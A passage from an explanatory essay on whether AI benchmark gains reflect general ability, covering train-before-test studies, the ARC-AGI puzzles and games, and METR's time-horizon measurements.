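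If unequal preparation distorts comparisons on one benchmark, it should also make different benchmarks disagree about which model is best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters separately on the training sets of 24 benchmarks, which covered subjects including mathematics, medicine and common sense. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned versions. They ranked the models on each benchmark's test before and after fine-tuning.

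They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau tends to be lower than the rank correlation Epoch AI used. In the earlier example of five models with a rank correlation of 0.7, tau is 0.6.

Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models the same way before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had poor agreement with nearly every other benchmark, rose from an average tau of 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between mathematics and medical tests rose from 0.59 to 0.77, close to the level among medical tests alone (0.80). The first principal component explained 70% of the variation before practice and 86% after it, or 93% among Qwen models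 alone.

The fine-tuning itself might have produced this agreement, for example by making all the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (tau of 0.78), so fine-tuning is very unlikely to have created the order. The agreement was much weaker for models already trained to follow instructions (0.51). The researchers expected this, because such training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

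This is better evidence for a common ability than the correlations in raw scores, because it removes one of the ways developers can make scores rise together or diverge. Zhang and colleagues call the ability "model potential", meaning how well a model can do a task after practice on up to 50,000 examples of it. A model could have high potential and still fail at a task it hasn't been prepared for. Developers would then still have to prepare it for one kind of task after another, as in the narrow-puzzle reading, but a model that did well after practice on one kind of task would also do well after practice on most others.

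As with the raw scores that Kearns analysed, model size probably accounts for much of the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rose with training compute. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement. Most were multiple-choice, and the researchers left out six that behaved oddly in fine-tuning, such as by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The same agreement among models of similar size, on tasks with little in common, would be harder to show and more informative.

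### Practice without a training set

Many reasoning benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute training data can affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

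Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions and supplies the correct answer to only one of them. The model first practises on that example until it has learned the form of the task. It then answers each of the other questions 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, whether or not that answer is right.

To check whether practising on test questions without the answers amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel let models practise this way on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had learned something about the type of problem and not just about those particular questions. Giving models equal practice of this kind also raised the correlation between their results on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91.

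Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already specialised in mathematics, with versions that other teams had trained further to reason, many of them by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but that lead almost disappeared after all the models had practised. The gap also narrowed on MATH500 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, from 49 points to 6. The base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

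Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity. They cite a similar argument by Yue and colleagues (2025), that reinforcement learning makes a model better at producing solutions it could already reach but adds no new patterns of reasoning. The voting method somewhat supports this view. The model receives no correct solutions to learn from except the one example, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability.

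However, the practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, roughly the same training the other teams had used. If such training teaches reasoning quickly, the base model would have caught up in that case too. The experiment shows that a short period of training can replace a longer one, but not whether the training teaches reasoning or only how to show reasoning the model could already do. The comparison is also uneven, because the scores before practice came from other teams' papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. Those tests cut answers off at 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

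One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead over the base model after practice. These models learned from solutions written by the much stronger R1, and Wang and Heckel take the lasting lead as a sign that a strong teacher can pass on reasoning ability that practice alone does not bring out. Their results therefore suggest that familiarity does not explain all gains on reasoning benchmarks, even for small models.

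A capable model can also score low on a new test because the task is unfamiliar, which is another reason to distrust a low first score. On a benchmark of real hospital cases, where a model reads a patient's records and names the disease, training on the task raised the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, from 69% to 86%. Two small Qwen models reached roughly the accuracy of human doctors.

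The method can fail badly when a model starts with too little grasp of the task. Without the initial example, one small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. Voting is also unsuitable for programming, where two correct programs can look very different. Wang and Heckel have not tried the method on agents.

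### Hardt's account of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both fine-tuning studies, gives his own interpretation in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He compares a model's score to the exam result of a student who may have crammed. To identify the better student rather than the better-prepared one, an examiner has to adjust for preparation. Since outsiders can't find out what a model trained on, Hardt would give every model the same preparation instead of trying to forbid it.

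*Training on the Test Task* makes the same point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way. The analogy also shows why familiarity is hard to dismiss as fake, since altitude training does make runners faster in Mexico City. Finding out who is fastest at sea level would still require a race at sea level.

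Hardt thinks competition over benchmarks drove real progress, although nobody had a good theory of why it should. He attributes this to benchmarks ranking models reliably even when the scores themselves mean little. Besides the ImageNet evidence described earlier, he cites ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main image-recognition designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

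On this account, a score of 96% on GPQA can't be interpreted in isolation. The benchmark was useful only while it could rank models, and only to the extent that they were equally prepared. Hardt cautions that rankings can still be unreliable, because combining many tasks into one ranking makes it sensitive to irrelevant changes. Adding a few weak models to the comparison, for example, can reorder the strongest ones. He also worries that evaluators will run out of ways to test models that are more capable than the evaluators themselves. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

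Giving every model equal practice on a benchmark makes comparisons between them fair, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' question of whether any single model can reason more generally. The best model will score highest, but all of them may still do badly on tasks unlike those they practised.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers use reinforcement learning most heavily in mathematics and coding, so whether benchmark saturation shows general progress depends a good deal on whether the gains from that training carry over to other subjects. Wang and Heckel's experiment on reasoning models does not test this, because the models were both trained and tested on mathematics. The hospital cases do not test it either, because the models were trained on those same cases.

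A direct test would start with two copies of one model and train only one of them on mathematics. If that copy then did better on contract law, something would have carried over. The equal-practice studies suggest also giving both copies the same practice with legal questions before comparing them, because the mathematics training may only teach an answer format. But this practice could hide a real benefit if mathematics had taught the model to cope with unfamiliar formats, so the results with and without it are both worth reporting.

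The MMLU-Pro results give a small reason to doubt that practice carries over widely. Models that had practised on questions with four options were apparently still at a disadvantage with ten, although the subjects and the basic task were much the same. But those were base models trained to imitate correct answers, and reinforcement learning may carry over differently. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning helps with tasks that no program can check, a question that matters more for long tasks and real work.

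### How far this applies to frontier models

None of these experiments included a frontier model. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the newest in the original study dated from mid-2024. The experiments on reasoning models used base models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial developers do not readily allow fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work on the leading models.

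Familiarity with the exam format may matter less for frontier models. Newer models gained little from further multiple-choice practice because they had already had plenty, and learning to answer with a letter raises a model's score only once. Developers were already training on such formats by May 2024, when GPT-4o scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond, so learning to pick between four options cannot account for most of the later rise to 96%.

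Familiarity with the kinds of problem, and with long written reasoning, could account for more of the gains. In the small Qwen and Llama models, a few hundred rounds of practice brought out abilities that had seemed to require elaborate training. But the base models already had much of the skill that their mathematics tests required. Frontier models have since solved problems that a model with 7 billion parameters could not solve after any amount of practice, so their gains must also come from something else, whether larger models, better data or longer training.

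The finding about rankings may also apply less well to frontier models. Zhang and colleagues compared models that differed enormously in size, but the leading companies' models are much closer together, so small differences in specialisation could decide which ranks first. If the companies allowed it, researchers could give the top models equal practice on an unfamiliar task and see whether the Claude models' strength in software and relative weakness in mathematics persisted. If both disappeared, that would suggest the companies' models were similar but had been trained for different benchmarks.

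## Puzzles designed so that practice does not help

A test's designer can try to make practice useless instead of giving every model the same practice. In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to write puzzles that practice would not help solve, so that higher scores would have to come from greater general ability. AI systems have since gone from near zero to high scores on three successive versions. Whether these gains show general progress depends on whether practice helped.

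### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and distinguishes this from skill at a particular task. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each game. Developers can produce skill at a task with enough training, as they did with AlphaGo. A fair measure of intelligence therefore has to account for what the test-taker already knew, how much it had practised, and how far the test differed from the practice.

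Chollet also distinguished tasks that are new to a system's developers from tasks that are new only to the system. Even if a model has never seen a particular puzzle, developers who know the format can train it on thousands of similar ones. If the developers did not anticipate the task either, they cannot have adapted the model to it in advance.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a typical puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background that form several shapes, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the cells inside the closed shapes are yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver then gets one more starting grid and has to produce the result exactly.

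Solving these puzzles takes no vocabulary or science, only a basic sense of objects and shapes that people have from early childhood. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions should not help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and an annual contest.

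The puzzles were much harder for computers. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did worse, rising only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while their scores on many other tests rose sharply. Chollet took this as evidence that models trained only to predict text can retrieve and blend patterns from their training data but cannot adapt to something new.

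Scores rose in 2024. The best contest entries reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

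Chollet called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). Chollet also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist for training, but the format was therefore familiar to both o3 and its developers. In a later post, also collected by Willison, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He considered a system that failed it to have almost none of that ability, but took a pass to show only that a system had some.

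### Harder grids and home-made practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out that certain shapes are symbols for an instruction. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every one was solvable. These people took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on the first version.

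The best score in the 2025 contest was 24%. The winning team, from NVIDIA, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on many artificial puzzles and added test-time training. ARC Prize (2025) considered "refinement loops" the year's main advance. In these loops, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. In the talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that training larger models on more text had "plateaued on true generalization".

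A year later, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the best reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest systems must run offline on modest hardware, so these were not the leading companies' largest models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, and compressed it to fit the permitted hardware. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. One version also learned from the system's earlier attempts through reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

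A general-purpose model can evidently do most of the solving now, whereas the 2020 winner needed a library of hand-written operations. But Faisal also reports that a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. A model that small cannot have much general knowledge, so specialised training seems to be enough to solve a fair part of ARC-AGI-2.

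The foundation accepts that practice can help on both grid tests. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would differ much from ones the model had practised. The foundation believes leading models have had this kind of exposure, deliberately or not.

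Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as rows of integers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the integers' colours. But Gemini's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those integers in ARC. The model had almost certainly learned from ARC material. That alone does not show how much the exposure raised its score, since a model can recognise a test's format and still have to work out each new rule.

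### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No one explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by trial and error what moves, what is dangerous and what completes a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

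The foundation made these changes to test exploration and planning, and to make practice less useful. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private set has harder games and many rules that do not appear in the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, its developers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

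Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because trying every possible move until something works shows little understanding. For each completed level it is

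$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. A game's score is a weighted average over its levels, capped at 100%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, mainly because it failed to complete most levels, not because the scoring formula is harsh. Testers stop a model after it takes five times as many actions as a human, so any level it completes earns at least about 4% of that level's points. A total of 0.5% therefore means that it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

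### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

Scores were still below 1% in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, but they then rose quickly. The scores in the table come from private games the foundation reserves for testing commercial models. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The last column shows scores with a provider adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

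| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

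*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares two models in the same standard set-up, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise between models two months apart. News coverage often compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9% instead, but Astra got that score with a different harness, the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

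But that article's headline goes too far. The adapter preserves the model's earlier thinking and gives no hints about the games. People playing a game also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so using the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores and says that a future general AI should manage with the standard set-up too.

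With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand it invented as it played. Once a model had figured out a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected before launch that models would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 to $18 for a paid human participant.

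Part of the suddenness comes from how the games work and are scored. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model plays as efficiently as people whenever it completes one. If it has a 20% chance of completing each level it reaches, its average score will be about 2%. At 50%, the average rises to about 12%, and at 90%, to about 69%. Because failing one level locks all the later ones, steady improvement in the model can look like a sudden breakthrough in the score.

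### How much did the low scores understate?

Some models could do much better at these games than their first scores suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one public game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. The adapter later provided both features.

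OpenAI presented Sol's new 38.3% score as better than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier. The 30.2% is on the private-game scale, where it was about four times the previous record. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Purpose-built software can raise scores even further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and plan with it. With this software, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games without any change to the models. The figure is somewhat generous because, when the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers replayed that game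 with another model and kept the higher score.

Such results could mean that the models already had the reasoning ability, or that the people who wrote the software supplied some of it. An earlier experiment by the foundation suggests that both happen. It hired researchers to write software with three public games in mind, then tested that software on public games they had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently play some games once it had a suitable strategy for keeping track of them, but that strategy did not work for every game.

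### Preparation or general ability?

The history of the three tests gives sceptics of general progress considerable evidence. Developers had prepared systems for both grid tests, and models that had become good at the grids then scored below 1% on the games.

A harder test would lower scores whether models had made general progress or only solved a series of narrow puzzles, and the foundation designs each version around things that current models do badly. But the games were not dramatically harder for people. A successful player needed about eight minutes for a whole game, compared with five for a single ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The fall in scores is therefore more likely to reflect the change of format than difficulty alone, although some of it came from how the standard set-up handled memory.

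The foundation drew a similar conclusion from the grid tests. It argues that reasoning models can automate work where they already know enough about the subject and something can check their answers exactly. Human reasoning has no such limit, it says, so models remain tied to the tasks their developers prepare them for, even if that preparation now consists of examples of reasoning. This conclusion is close to the narrow-puzzle reading. The foundation published it in April 2026, when the best score on its games was still 0.5%.

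The results since then are harder to explain that way. Most of the rules in the private games do not appear in the public ones, so training on the public games would not have been enough. The scores of successive general-purpose models also rose from below 1% to above 80% in the same standard set-up. Training on a wide range of other puzzle games could still have produced the gains, and ARC Prize's account of Astra does not describe how OpenAI trained the model. But a skill that works on dozens of unfamiliar games with different rules is already fairly broad, however the model acquired it.

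AI systems have also reached high scores faster on each new version of the test. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3's result. Entrants in the offline contest took 20 months to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after its launch. Rising general ability should shorten the time each test lasts, but so should developers getting better at preparing for tests. Developers also had longer to prepare for ARC-AGI-3 than its launch date suggests, because the foundation had released three of the games for a preview contest in July 2025, nearly 14 months before Astra's result.

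Sceptics and optimists might both accept Chollet's condition for success on the games. In remarks published by Fast Company Middle East, he said that solving them the right way, "without brute forcing, without training on millions of games", would require the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale. Astra's low action counts rule out brute force during the test. Only OpenAI can say whether it had trained on anything like millions of games.

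After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not artificial general intelligence, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. ARC Prize also pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether a system can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. According to Faisal, its launch is planned for early 2027.

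### Questions that are easy for people

Sceptics also collect everyday questions that models get wrong even though they can solve advanced mathematics. In one popular example, a user wants to get their car cleaned at a nearby car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K word problem wrong. That problem is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

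The evidence slightly favors the view that such failures are fading together, as they should if progress is general. On SimpleBench, a test of roughly this kind of question, models came close to the average human score in about 18 months, and Epoch has the impression that new examples of such failures are getting harder to find. Epoch compares the mistakes to human cognitive biases, which often come from not thinking carefully enough. If the mistakes share a cause like that, many of them would fade at once.

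But many separate fixes would also raise the average on SimpleBench, and the surviving GSM8K problem shows that one failure can remain after many others are gone. To distinguish general progress from separate fixes, researchers would have to write new trick questions for each new model and keep them unpublished, so that developers couldn't fix the failures one by one. Epoch doubts that the mistakes matter much in practice, because it expects a model working on a longer task to notice and correct them.

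Epoch's staff found a failure that has had less publicity, so developers have had less reason to fix it. They bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part first appears. The best scored around 40%, while Epoch's informal trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Because the test used one piece of furniture and had no proper human baseline, the score is only a rough indication. Like the clock-reading failures described earlier, it also reflects vision more than general reasoning.

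### Which kinds of test still have room

Epoch AI sees the furniture test as an example of how to keep benchmarks useful. Most classic reasoning tests share four features: they use only text, an expert can finish them within hours, the answers are easy to grade, and experts do better than models. Tests with all four now saturate too quickly, so Epoch proposes dropping at least one of these features.

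The easiest option is to drop the text-only requirement. Epoch judges that models' visual and spatial reasoning lags behind their reasoning in text, and that one person could still make a worthwhile visual test in a week. Tests could also use longer tasks, such as big software projects or repeated rounds of a strategic card game, where people improve with experience. Just giving models more text to keep track of looks less promising. On one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, when no earlier model had reached 40%.

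Work that is hard to grade needs human judges, but Epoch points out that many professions already have them. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. AI systems could also submit papers to a law review or enter a short-story contest. Nobody designed these formats to test AI, though developers could still train for them.

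Finally, a test can require more than any expert can do. Epoch's collection of open mathematics problems contains questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but a program can check any proposed solution. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no obvious ceiling at the human level. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, so these tests avoid one of the main doubts about GPQA scores.

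Epoch described all four directions as far from saturated, and suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game tests arguably belonged among the visual tests on which models could still improve. Four months later, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

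## Long tasks and tasks without a checkable answer

To keep tests useful, Epoch AI suggested, among other things, longer tasks and work that is hard to grade. Both also help show how general progress is. A long task combines many steps, and developers can't train a model on that exact sequence in advance. Work without a checkable answer is hard to use in the kind of reinforcement learning that improved models at mathematics and coding, so gains on it are more likely to have carried over from other kinds of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on both.

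### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people with the right skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a few seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

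Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

A model then tries the tasks several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

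$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose human time equals its horizon. The formula is the same as in the earlier example with three benchmarks, using the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures difficulty by timing people.

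Suppose a model gets these results:

| Human time | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 8 hours | 37% |
| 32 hours | 16% |

The curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, one doubling above 2 hours and one below 8, so the time horizon is 4 hours. It crosses 80% at about 42 minutes. If a model released eight months later succeeds at 63% of the 8-hour tasks and 37% of the 32-hour ones, its horizon is 16 hours. The horizon has then doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months.

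Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. Both figures come from a single curve, so they are not independent. METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at tasks it usually fails. Those successes flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the model does as well as before on short tasks.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't predict how a model will do on every task of a given length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed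 results on the rest. Something other than length evidently makes some of these tasks much harder for it. The model may lack a skill they require, as the narrow-puzzle reading suggests, or it may have one general ability and human time may just be a rough measure of how hard a task is for it.

### Why the scale outlasts single benchmarks

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA and helped write METR's paper, explained in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the questions in a typical benchmark are all similarly hard. Such a benchmark saturates within a few years, and researchers then have to compare progress on one test with progress on a different one. Measuring tasks by how long they take people gives researchers a common scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and METR can add tasks that take a week or a month without starting a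 new scale.

The scale also measures a different kind of difficulty than GPQA does. Rein wanted to remove the effect of expertise and approximate the number of actions a task requires, partly to understand why models that could solve olympiad problems still struggled with errands such as booking a flight.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that this works in every case. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who can do each, but the equation seems harder. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the same doubt about other kinds of difficulty, such as persuading a hostile leader to end a war, which may have no sensible equivalent in hours. These objections are reasons not to use one number for all human work, but they matter less for comparing models on software tasks.

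A general improvement could lengthen a model's horizon. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its horizon is one hour, it has a 50% chance of getting through each hour. An eight-hour horizon requires a 92% chance, and a 40-hour horizon requires 98%. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon, so a model that became better at noticing its errors could suddenly manage much longer tasks of many kinds.

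Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. The calculation fits their data only roughly, because it gives an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while in their data it is a fifth as long. A developer could also teach a model to recover from mistakes in software without improving its recovery elsewhere.

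Any set of tasks has an upper limit, even though the scale does not. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and describes the task suite as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks solve this problem but are expensive to time. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of them, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

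### How fast the horizon has grown

METR has reported several doubling times, which depend on the models and tasks included.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
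| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the 3.6-month figure and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

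Growth since 2023 has clearly been faster than the seven-month trend METR first reported. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between two of the January figures, so it does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 days on its new one, about a fifth shorter. On the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

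### Does each doubling represent the same progress?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. The analysis used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

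METR's own notes suggest a possible reason. Its staff watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks could therefore differ in length mainly because one had longer instructions.

Models crossed the flat stretch when progress seemed to be speeding up. On METR's newer suite, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and some of that rapid growth may have required little extra ability. But growth stayed fast afterward. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. That estimate rests on two models from one company, but both are well past the flat stretch.

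*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in human completion times affect the trend. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it is an estimate or comes from a few successful attempts. The reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

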